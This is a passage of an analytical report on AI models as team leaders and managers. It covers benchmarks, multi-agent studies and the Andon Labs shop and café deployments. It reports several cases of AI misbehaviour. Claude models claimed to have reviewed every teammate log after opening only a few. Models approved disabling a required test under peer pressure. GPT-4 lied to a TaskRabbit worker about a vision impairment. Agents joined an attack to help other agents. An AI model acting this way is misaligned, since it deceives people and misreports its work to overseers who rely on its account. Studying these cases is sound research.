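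Each task puts the model in a team of two to five. One teammate follows a script and causes a problem, for example by pushing for a dangerous shortcut. After each message from the model, AI judges give it a label, such as complying or challenging, which determines the scripted teammate's next line. This way every model faces the same difficulty, as in psychology experiments where an actor poses as a participant. Any other teammates are AI models with their own private information.

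The model attempts each task in three versions:

1. In the alone version, it has all the facts and no teammates.
2. In the baseline version, it works in a team and the scripted teammate behaves well.
3. In the test version, the scripted teammate causes the problem. The model attempts this version three times.

Only the tasks that a model can solve alone count towards its score, so a model that cannot do the math in a task doesn't lose points for bad teamwork. Code checks the final result, and the overall score is the average of the eight dimension scores. Each model has its own set of scored tasks, and the weaker models' sets may be easier. When Wu and colleagues estimated the missing results to check for this, no model moved by more than two ranks.

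Of the 19 models tested, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at default settings, with 76.6 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 76.5. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.2. Every model passed most of the baseline tasks, but scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate caused a problem.

The table shows the average results of five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Dimension | Problem in the test | Passed |
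|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100% |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate keeps pushing for a dangerous shortcut | 96% |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate knows the decisive fact but does not see that it matters | 88% |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83% |
| Taking over | The model inherits work in which a weaker model cheated or wrote a false record | 81% |
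| Taking initiative | Something needs doing and it is nobody's job | 73% |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate who holds a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45% |
| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on its own split of resources and threatens to leave | 14% |

In one conflict task, two groups divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed a split worth a combined 39 points, the maximum. When the other negotiator threatened to walk away, Opus accepted a split worth 37. The flagship models accepted the other negotiator's weaker offer in 81% of these tests, although they always found the best split when working alone.

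The 14% figure understates how well the models handle conflict. A full pass requires the best possible agreement, but the deals the models accepted were worth 95% of the best joint total on average. Across all the models at default settings, 97% of the runs in which a model gave in ended in a valid agreement, compared with 61% of those in which it held firm but missed the best deal. Giving up two points to keep a partner may well be sensible, so a developer could not use the 14% to argue that a model cannot hold a group together.

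Giving in could harm a leader more, however, because a leader deals with the same people repeatedly. If members gain something whenever they threaten to leave, others may start making threats. The benchmark's tasks last only three to eight rounds of conversation, which is too short to show this.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes similar caution in a simulated company, where five models moved resources between departments based on conflicting advice from four advisors. The models could mostly produce valid plans, but the more deeply they engaged with the advice, the more moderate and hedged their decisions became.

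### Problems that nobody assigns

Failures of initiative matter more for leadership, because all the festival coordinator did was notice and repair failures. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, when a colleague who is on leave has an order worth £18,640 planned. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's list of orders and placed the colleague's order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. In a task about a surgery schedule, however, Opus caught a danger to a colleague's patient that Astra missed.

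Wu and colleagues studied six models more closely and found that 88 of 91 failures occurred because the model never noticed the problem. Models that did notice acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the six models took the initiative in 92% of tests on a quiet workday but only 72% on a busy one. If the festival coordinator caught failures at those two rates, the festival would have an 87% chance of going ahead on a quiet day and a 75% chance on a busy one.

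The results also help show whether a general measure of capability could replace a test of leadership. Across 17 models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.92 with an index of general capability, so stronger models are usually better teammates. But Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored within one point of each other on that index and 11 points apart on teamwork. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score but came fourth in teamwork. Even with that correlation, the spread of teamwork scores among equally capable models would be about 39% of the spread among all models. The benchmark measures only teamwork, so the correlation between general capability and leadership could be lower.

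### Pressure and checking in larger teams

Wu and colleagues also enlarged some teams to as many as sixteen teammates. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates present, it approved in 8%, so the increase came from teammates backing the request, not from the larger team alone. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

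In another task, models checked their teammates' work, as a manager might. Each teammate handed in code and a log of its tests, and one had deleted log entries that would have revealed a forbidden change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes opened only a few logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all the logs. Across both models, this never happened with one or four teammates, but it happened in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time.

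The cause was the amount of work the models had to check. With four teammates and sixteen pieces of code, the two Claude models made the false claim in 27 of 56 runs. With sixteen teammates and four pieces of code, they made it in none of 16 runs. Every flagship model that opened the altered log reported the deletion, so these models could recognize the misconduct. The two Claude models failed because they did not open the log.

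### A model in charge of a project

A teammate who checks work or fills a gap is doing part of a leader's job, but somebody else has chosen the goal and divided up the work. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, studied models that manage a whole project. They describe it as a partially observable stochastic game, a mathematical model of several decision makers who each see only part of the situation, may want different things, and cannot fully predict the results of their actions. At any moment the state of the project is

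s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

- G is a graph of the tasks, with an arrow wherever one task depends on another. At the festival, an arrow would lead from building the stage to wiring it.
- W is the set of workers, with their skills, availability and cost.
- C is the record of messages between them.
- X is the collection of documents and other products they have finished.
- U is the weight that the client gives to aims such as cost, speed and quality. The client may change these weights partway through.

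At each step the manager can gather information, change the graph, assign a task or send a message. Its reward depends on finishing the project the way the client prefers, with penalties for breaking rules. Each worker can have a separate reward, so a worker might put its own tasks ahead of the project. Masters and colleagues therefore look for more than an efficient schedule. In their ideal solution, no participant would gain by changing only their own behavior, and no alternative would benefit one participant without hurting another.

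The simulator MA-Gym is based on this model and has 20 projects, such as launching an airline route or recalling a product. Its teams combine AI workers and simulated human workers. GPT-5 managed each project five times with each of three methods: choosing each action by reasoning about the current state, assigning every task to a suitable worker at the start, or taking actions that the simulator picked at random. The scores run from 0 to 1.

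| How GPT-5 managed | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Assigning everything at the start achieved more and was faster in 16 of the 20 projects, but it followed the rules less well. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks had to wait for the simulated humans. It completed 80% of the tasks in its plans but earned only 31% of the points for goals, which suggests that much of the work it organized did not produce what the client needed. None of the three approaches did well on goals, rules and time together.

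Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. The simulator may have made the harm look larger than it is, because it stopped each project after 100 management actions and the step-by-step manager had to use them one at a time.

They also compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 broke tasks into smaller ones 14.5 times as often and added links between dependent tasks 26 times as often, while GPT-4.1 sent 2.4 times as many messages. GPT-5 achieved more goals but was no better at following rules or dealing with the client. Both models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would manage a team.

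### The same workers under different managers

Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, come closer to measuring a leadership contribution, because they gave 12 managers identical AI workers. The manager could read only text, so it had to send images and recordings to workers that could handle them. It also decided which files and tools each worker could use. Its score is

task completion × average of four management scores

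The four management scores measure whether workers used the tools and files they received, whether workers who only needed to read files could also change them, and whether images and sound went to workers who used them. The best manager, Claude Fable 5, completed 74.4% of the tasks and averaged 80.6% on management, for an overall score of 60.0%. Ten of the other models scored between 43.9% and 53.8%, and the weakest scored 15.3%.

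Every model gave out access too freely, and workers used fewer than half of the files they received. Giving too much access is mainly a security problem, but it lowers the score even when the work is right. The manager also reads text and writes the final answer itself, so differences between managers reflect their own technical skill as well as their leadership.

Favoritism can also lead models to assign tasks to the wrong workers. *DecisionBench* (2026), which tests how 11 models delegate to one another, documents that they favor models of their own kind, a bias similar to that of AI judges.

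### When AI teams benefit from a leader

Even a good manager adds little to a team that does not need one. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the direct evidence as contradictory on whether a manager's authority helps teams of AI agents. Two studies help explain why the results vary.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared AI teams to networks of computers that share a job. A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, limits how much faster *s* workers can finish than one:

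speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that workers can do at the same time. With five workers, the limit is about 3.6 if p is 0.9 but only 1.2 if p is 0.2. No leader can beat this limit without finding a different way to do the work.

Teams of up to five agents worked on sets of 20 programming tasks. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median speedup over a single agent was 0.88, so the typical team was slower. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. When each agent was assigned its tasks at the start, the median speedup was 1.36, and the median number of failed software tests fell from 19 to 4.

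Messages accounted for part of the overhead. If eight people at the festival all have to keep in touch with each other, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, while a coordinator needs to keep in touch with only eight people. But fixed roles left teams waiting longer for their slowest member, because nobody else could pick up that agent's work. The experiment is good evidence that a clear division of work helps AI teams, but it provides no evidence that a model can produce one, because the researchers assigned the tasks.

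*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested whether leadership helps AI agents settle on an answer. Three agents first answered a question independently, and the majority answer was the starting point. Simple rules based on three theories of leadership then determined the next step. A "transactional" leader checks answers against a standard, a "transformational" leader sets a shared goal and sends agents to explore different approaches, and a "situational" leader reopens the discussion only when the agents disagree.

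Kwak tried the three styles with three models on four sets of questions, which makes 36 combinations. Only two did significantly better than the first vote. A leader's gain over that vote is

P(majority wrong) × recovery − P(majority right) × breakage

where recovery is the share of wrong majorities that the leader corrects, and breakage is the share of right ones that it spoils. Across all the questions, the situational leader's recovery was 0.140 and its breakage 0.041. It therefore helps only if the first vote is wrong more than about 23% of the time, since 0.041 / (0.140 + 0.041) ≈ 0.23.

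Kwak concludes that a leader improves on open discussion when the first vote is unreliable, the team can find a better answer, and the agents would not find it by talking among themselves. Zaccaro and colleagues similarly hold that leaders should do whatever the group is not handling adequately. The evidence on when a leader does not help is much stronger, because only one model on one set of questions met all three conditions. In that case, the situational leader got 51% of the questions right, compared with 43% for open discussion. On hard math problems, open discussion did better than the situational leader with all three models.

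Kwak's leaders were fixed rules rather than AI models using their own judgment. When Kwak let a model coordinate the team freely, accuracy with one of the three models fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points across all four sets of questions. In the one case where leadership had helped, the free coordinator did 6 points worse than the situational rules.

AI agents also rarely put themselves in charge. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examines 707 runs in which copies of one model worked together through a forum. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of them throughout the run in only five of those 149.

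In one of these five runs, an agent organized its team of five for about five hours. It divided the work, set rules, settled disputes and assigned each teammate a named step in a relay. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while the agent was in charge, and to 73.05 after it stopped. The run shows that a model can take on much of a leader's work without being told to. But the team finished fourth of ten teams of that size, so it's not clear that the team gained from this.

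### What carries over to people

Findings that depend on the tasks or on the model's own habits are the most likely to apply to human teams. Amdahl's law, for example, limits a building crew as much as a group of AI agents. A model that reports on sixteen logs after opening only four might well summarize sixteen people's reports after reading only four.

Findings that depend on how the followers behave are less likely to carry over to human teams, because AI agents do not get tired, look for another job or resent taking orders from a machine. The formal model by Masters and colleagues allows workers to have their own interests, but in their simulator workers leave at times set by the scenario, however well the manager treats them. Wu and colleagues' scripted teammates can get upset or threaten to leave, but their lines are fixed and they may give way once the model responds the right way.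 A real person might stay angry or pretend to agree.

AI agents may be too willing to follow other agents. Wu and colleagues cite METR's finding that models joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were inclined to help other agents. A model that easily organizes such agents might have much more trouble persuading people.

The festival example shows how much this could matter. The coordinator's gain was calculated with each person's reliability staying at 0.9. If people dislike the coordinator and their reliability falls to 0.7, the chance of success is only 32%, compared with 43% with no coordinator. The coordinator stops being useful once reliability drops below 0.75. A simulation whose workers are equally reliable under every manager would miss this loss and show the full gain.

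A good teammate is also not necessarily a good leader, because a teammate shows initiative by doing a job that nobody owns, while a leader often has to assign it to someone else and make sure it gets done. Wu and colleagues' benchmark also awards points for refusing a dangerous shortcut, which reflects a model's inclinations rather than its abilities.

AI followers can also make a model look like a worse leader than it would be with people. Human members often notice gaps in the plan, settle quarrels themselves or tell the leader that an instruction makes no sense. A model that scores low with AI workers might therefore still be able to help a human group.

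## What happened when AI models managed real people?

AI models have hired real staff, scheduled their work and ordered supplies for them, but have been bad at following up. In a San Francisco shop, a model wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and let one employee repeatedly arrive late until its developers told it to look up the policy. None of these deployments included a comparable business run by a human manager, so they do not show how much better a person would have done. Controlled experiments do compare models with people, but each covers only a small part of a leader's work.

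### Andon Market

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulation, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

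In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, and that no human approved its orders for tinned seafood or its changes to the staff schedule in advance. It asked Andon Labs for help when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. This is Luna's own account rather than a log, but it fits what happened later, when an employee's lateness didn't prompt Luna to ask for help because no tool had broken.

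Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held phone interviews, and offered some applicants work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless someone asked, to avoid confusing candidates and putting good ones off. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, since they had no retail experience. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) counts three employees before the dismissal, including a part-timer.

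This is some evidence that people will work for a leader they have never met. But the job was legal, paid shop work, and the employer on paper was Andon Labs, so it is weak evidence of whether people would take risks for such a leader.

The magazine Success reported that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. With so few employees, a difference in experience could explain the gap as easily as bias could. The same article says Luna spotted an employee on their phone during a quiet hour and then added a rule about it to the employee handbook.

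Luna was worse at keeping track of things. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It tried to hire a painter who turned out to be in Afghanistan. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need up for sale.

In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorized the employee in the shop to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, some of which Luna never answered, and the mugs arrived broken. The shop had the weakness that Malone and Crowston describe in centralized arrangements. When Luna, at the center, failed, an employee who could easily have sold the mugs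 had no authority to do so.

### The dismissal

Six days before hiring its staff, Luna wrote a handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarizing an article from The Decoder, reports that the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone, and that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the late arrivals.

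A festival coordinator who noticed only about a third of the failures could still help by fixing those. Luna did worse because its records led to no fixes for weeks.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, describes two problems besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna explicitly ordered the employee to stop.

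Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit," as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the rule but at first recommended only a warning. A staff member pointed out that the employee had already been through formal talks, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

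Reports disagree about whether Luna had given any warnings. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training, as does Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on an article in TIME. But Andon Labs had reported that Luna and Mona, the agent running its café in Stockholm, issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* helps reconcile these accounts by confirming that a staff member told the model about earlier warnings before it changed its recommendation. Most likely, the count of 27 covers an earlier period, and Luna later warned this employee but neither followed its own policy nor remembered the warnings. Either way, any warnings had no consequences until people intervened.

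The reports also disagree about which model Luna ran on. AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*, written before the dismissal, names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Next Web repeats that name in its story about the dismissal. The Star and TechFeed both name the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs probably opened the shop with Sonnet 4.6 and upgraded Luna later. If so, Luna may have run on both models during the weeks of inaction, so those weeks aren't a reliable measure of either model.

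Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, since the employee was late to three shifts in four. A good manager could also have given a formal warning after the third late arrival, which might have solved the problem and kept the employee.

### The same decision with other models

Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs.

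With only three runs per model, the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any one model. A model that recommends dismissal 37% of the time would recommend it in all three runs in one set out of twenty, and a model that never recommends it in three runs might still do so up to 63% of the time.

The replay also tested only the last step. Each model received the record and a request for a decision, which Luna had lacked for weeks. The replay shows that most of these models can reach a firm conclusion about an employee when asked, but not whether any of them would have raised the question unprompted. Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark suggests that this is where models usually fail.

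Hiring a replacement also went badly. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. In all 21 replays, the models made the same recommendation and read the candidate's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what the last employee had done, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

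Luna could not reach any of the candidate's references. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway and then again recommended hiring the candidate. Of the 21 replays, 17 produced the same recommendation. Andon Labs finally ruled that Luna had to speak to at least one reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

Reminding the models of the evidence was nearly enough in the dismissal case, because they could weigh it once they had it. Better memory alone would not have fixed the hiring, since most models gave the evidence too little weight even with it in front of them.

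By late summer, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,200. Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense. But any new shop spends money on decoration and stock before it earns much, so it's unclear from the balance alone how much of the loss came from bad management.

### Andon Café

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a Stockholm café managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona heads a small team of AI agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened the résumés, held phone interviews and made the offers.

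Mona also coped with most of the Swedish regulations, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, but had more trouble with ordering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

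The eggs show how followers can help a leader. Mona could not see what was obvious to everyone in the kitchen, but it listened when the baristas told it. A simulated worker with a fixed script might have tried to cook the eggs. The shelf is less encouraging because the staff used it to show customers Mona's mistakes, a sign that they did not take Mona very seriously as a manager.

By mid-May the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent most of its budget of more than $21,000. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* described it as struggling to make a profit, and it still was six months later. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as customers spend.

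Sales of $5,700 in roughly a month average about $190 a day. Ten customers would each have to spend $19 to match that, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich, so sales have probably fallen since the opening. Curiosity may have brought in many of the early customers.

The model costs more to run than the café earns, but this is weak evidence against the argument that AI could make a difference by offering cheap coordination. Fewer than ten purchases bring in so little that a human manager's daily wage in Stockholm would probably exceed it too. The café's main problem is a lack of customers, which a cheaper manager would not fix.

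Across the two businesses, Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off. If they had been refusing even 11% of requests, they would have approved 26 in a row only about one time in twenty. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the requests may all have been reasonable. But Luna granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result, and it let one employee work seven days a week, which may have broken California labor law. In both cases it gave an employee what they asked for without working out how that would affect anyone else.

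### An event in a park

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents share a group chat and work towards open-ended goals. It tested what models can do with volunteers instead of paid shop staff. In the spring of 2025 it asked four agents to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. The agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

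The agents spent 26 days organizing an event, which took place in a San Francisco park in June. They wrote the story, agreed on a date and place, and spread the word. The event drew 23 people, under a quarter of the target, and the guests were not employees. A human volunteer hosted it because none of the agents could be there.

An event like this resembles the street festival, except that hardly any part of it was essential. A gathering in a park needs no stage or power supply, and if half the guests stay at home, the rest can still meet. It therefore took much less coordination than a task in which eight people all depend on one another. The guests also had an unusual reason to come, because they could see what AI agents had organized. A human organizer with the same story but without that novelty might have drawn fewer people, but nobody ran that comparison.

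Later in 2025 the Village asked its agents to design and run an experiment on human subjects. The agents recruited around 40 people to fill in a survey but left out the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare. Once again, the agents found it easier to recruit people than to make good use of them.

Both projects used models that are now old, so the 23 guests are better evidence of what newer agents can do than the botched experiment is of their limits.

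### Hiring people by the task

An AI model that needs a person for a short task can use a gig worker instead of an employee. The best-known case dates from 2023, when evaluators who later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

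A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4 and steered it towards TaskRabbit. GPT-4's contribution was a convincing message. People often cite this as proof that a model can recruit human help on its own, which overstates what happened.

Luna did considerably more in 2026. It found painters and a furniture contractor through the review site Yelp, and the shop has a finished mural. Its failed attempt to hire a painter in Afghanistan shows the limits of its checking, but the mistake did little harm because someone else could do the job. Small jobs with visible results are the easiest to give to strangers, because whoever hires them can see whether the work is done.

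In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents post jobs for people directly. When a reporter for Wired looked for work there, most of the offers were to publicize AI companies. The site therefore provides little evidence that agents use it to get complicated work done.

Gig work also removes much of what makes leading people difficult. A worker who does one task for a fixed price doesn't need a lasting commitment, knowledge of the wider plan or relationships with the other workers. But the model then has to connect the tasks itself. It has to keep track of who did what, pass on results and detect when a piece is missing, and Luna did these things badly.

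### Memory, initiative, enforcement and judgment

The failures at the shop and the café fall into four groups. Some groups are much easier to fix than others, so they matter differently for safety.

| What failed | Examples | What human help changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The handbook, the rota, the earlier warnings | Luna found the handbook as soon as someone told it to search |
| Initiative | Weeks of lateness with no review of the employee | One prompt started the review |
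| Enforcement | 11 late arrivals left out of the record, 26 of 26 leave requests approved, an order to stop with no consequences | Luna recommended dismissal after a staff member supplied the facts |
| Judgment | The replacement, the eggs, the seven-day weeks | Reminders helped with references, but most replays still recommended the candidate |

Memory looks like the easiest problem to fix. A program that gave the model the handbook every Monday would have been enough, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. An evaluator who treated Luna's forgetfulness as a limit on the model would be making the elicitation mistake that Clymer and colleagues warn about, because better scaffolding might quickly fix the forgetfulness.

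A weekly reminder, for example to review each employee's record, might also partly make up for the model's lack of initiative. It would not help with problems that nobody thought to include in the reminder. Andon Labs knew to ask about the lateness because its staff had already noticed it.

Enforcement is harder to interpret, because Luna may have been either unable to hold people to its rules or inclined to please them. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may lead them to grant an employee's request for a day off. Petersson expects this to change, since companies increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. If Luna was lenient by inclination, its behavior gives little support to a safety argument based on inability, because more training or a sterner instruction could remove the leniency. In the replays, the newer and more capable models were more willing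 to dismiss the employee than GPT-4o was, which fits this reading.

Poor judgment is the weakness most likely to reflect a real limit in the models' ability to manage people. All seven models wanted to hire the same doubtful candidate, and most still wanted to when the warning signs were spelled out. But this was only one candidate for one job, and nobody knows whether that person would have done badly.

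Anthropic found something similar in Project Vend, in which it and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. A second phase used a stronger model and better tools for tracking customers and stock. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but the model was still naive about contracts and about people who pretended to be someone else.

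### What the settings supplied for free

Andon Labs employs everyone who works for Luna and Mona and guarantees their pay and legal protection, whatever the business makes, so the two AIs never had to win their staff's loyalty. An employee who thinks the shop is failing has little reason to leave. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity", although he worried that the shop was losing money. Others described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews, and they may have stayed for the wages.

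Andon Labs also provided the legal standing needed to rent premises and hire staff, because an AI agent can't sign a lease or be an employer. The company would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision.

Andon Market also got free publicity, and its website lists coverage in The New York Times, USA Today, NBC News and a local television station. Few new boutiques get that much attention in their first month, yet the shop still lost money. Barmann sees no purpose in it beyond marketing for Andon Labs. *Andon Labs*, the company's Y Combinator profile, describes its aim as building organizations that run without people in the loop, so both a success and an amusing failure bring it useful attention. Most of what outsiders know about the two businesses comes from the company.

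Finally, the agents needed people to intervene at important points, and without that help the employee might still be opening the shop an hour late. People prompted the review, corrected the first recommendation, delivered the bad news and blocked the replacement.

A model that had to build a secret group from nothing would face a much harder job than Luna did. A model advising a human leader might not, because the leader could remind it of its own plan, as Andon Labs did for Luna. Many of Andon Labs' interventions took only a sentence or two. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that Luna needed help, because help would be available in the most important case, where a model advises a human leader.

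### Experiments with comparison groups

A leader's contribution can come from something very simple. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had about 4,000 people play a coloring game in 230 groups. Each player occupied one point in a network of 20, could see only their neighbors, and had to choose a color that none of those neighbors had. Groups often got stuck because a choice that worked among one player's neighbors could prolong a conflict elsewhere in the network.

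In some groups, simple bots took three of the 20 places. When these bots sat at the center of the network and chose a color at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. Their occasional random choices led people to abandon arrangements that looked fine locally but could not work for the whole group. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time did not bring the same benefit.

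These bots had no plan, no persuasive skill and no understanding of anyone. They would have scored low on any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, yet they changed what a group of people could achieve. Low scores on individual abilities therefore can't rule out an effect on a group. The result comes from an abstract game with one shared goal, so noise might not help a shop.

Handling disagreement is closer to a leader's daily work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that mediates between people with different political opinions. Each member of a small group writes down a view. The system drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks the one it expects to have the broadest support. The members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it.

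Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. The festival's caterer and singer might both endorse a fair summary of their quarrel and still refuse to work together. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find words a group will accept, which is one part of settling a conflict.

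In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 participants to make advertisements for a think tank, paired with either another person or an AI agent. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people with an AI partner were 60% more productive per worker. They sent fewer social messages and spent less time editing text directly. Their text was better, but pairs of people produced better images. When the advertisements ran online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

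The AI here was a partner with no authority over anyone, and a pair has none of the dependencies that make larger groups hard to run. The fall in social messages could be a warning sign for a leader, because chat may help keep a team together over several months, even if it seems like wasted time when two people have an afternoon to write advertisements.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) looked at the person in charge instead. It tested a planning tool that drafts messages and tracks replies for someone coordinating other people, who can set policies and step in at any point. Ten participants tried it over two days with simulated respondents, and two people then used it for real coordination. They hesitated to delegate at first but relied on the tool more as they saw how it behaved. The study is far too small to show whether coordination improved, but it suggests that a model's part in running a group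 might grow gradually, as a leader who remains formally in charge delegates more of the work.

In the largest trial, an AI conducted job interviews, a task that managers usually do themselves. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Transcripts suggest that the AI drew out more of the information that recruiters needed.

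The trial's results can be reconciled with Luna's because human recruiters made all the hiring decisions in the trial, using the interview and a standard skills test. The AI only had to ask good questions and listen, thousands of times, without getting tired or skipping any. Luna could do that too, but it went wrong when it had to decide what the answers meant. It interviewed a weak candidate and favored hiring them whatever the evidence.

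## How could an AI's contribution as a leader be measured?

Economists have a way to measure how much a person's leadership adds to a group, and researchers could use it for AI models too. The main difficulty is that a group with excellent members may do well under a poor leader. A test with real people and a task lasting weeks would need hundreds of teams to show that a model leads well, and possibly thousands to show that it can't.

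### Separating the leader from the team

Researchers first test each person's skill at the work. They then assign each leader at random to several groups and predict each group's result from its members' skills. If a leader's groups keep doing better than predicted, the leader is the most likely reason, because nothing else connects those groups.

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, measured how much ordinary team members contribute to their groups. They gave 255 people individual tests of memory, pattern recognition and numerical search, then put each person into up to four random groups of three that worked on similar problems. Some people consistently made their groups do better than the members' individual scores predicted. A member who was one standard deviation better in this respect raised the group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as a member who was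 one standard deviation better at the task itself.

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to managers. The experiment had 555 participants in 728 groups, and each manager led four different pairs of workers, for about 15 minutes per pair. The groups solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A group's score was its lowest score on the three kinds, so a group that neglected one kind did badly overall, as at the street festival. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the overall score, but had to ask the workers which kind of problem had the lowest score.

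The researchers predicted each group's result with the equation

G = γ_M X_M + γ_W X_W + ε

- G is the group's result, in standard deviations above or below the average group.
- X_M is the manager's own score on the individual tests, and X_W is the workers' combined score.
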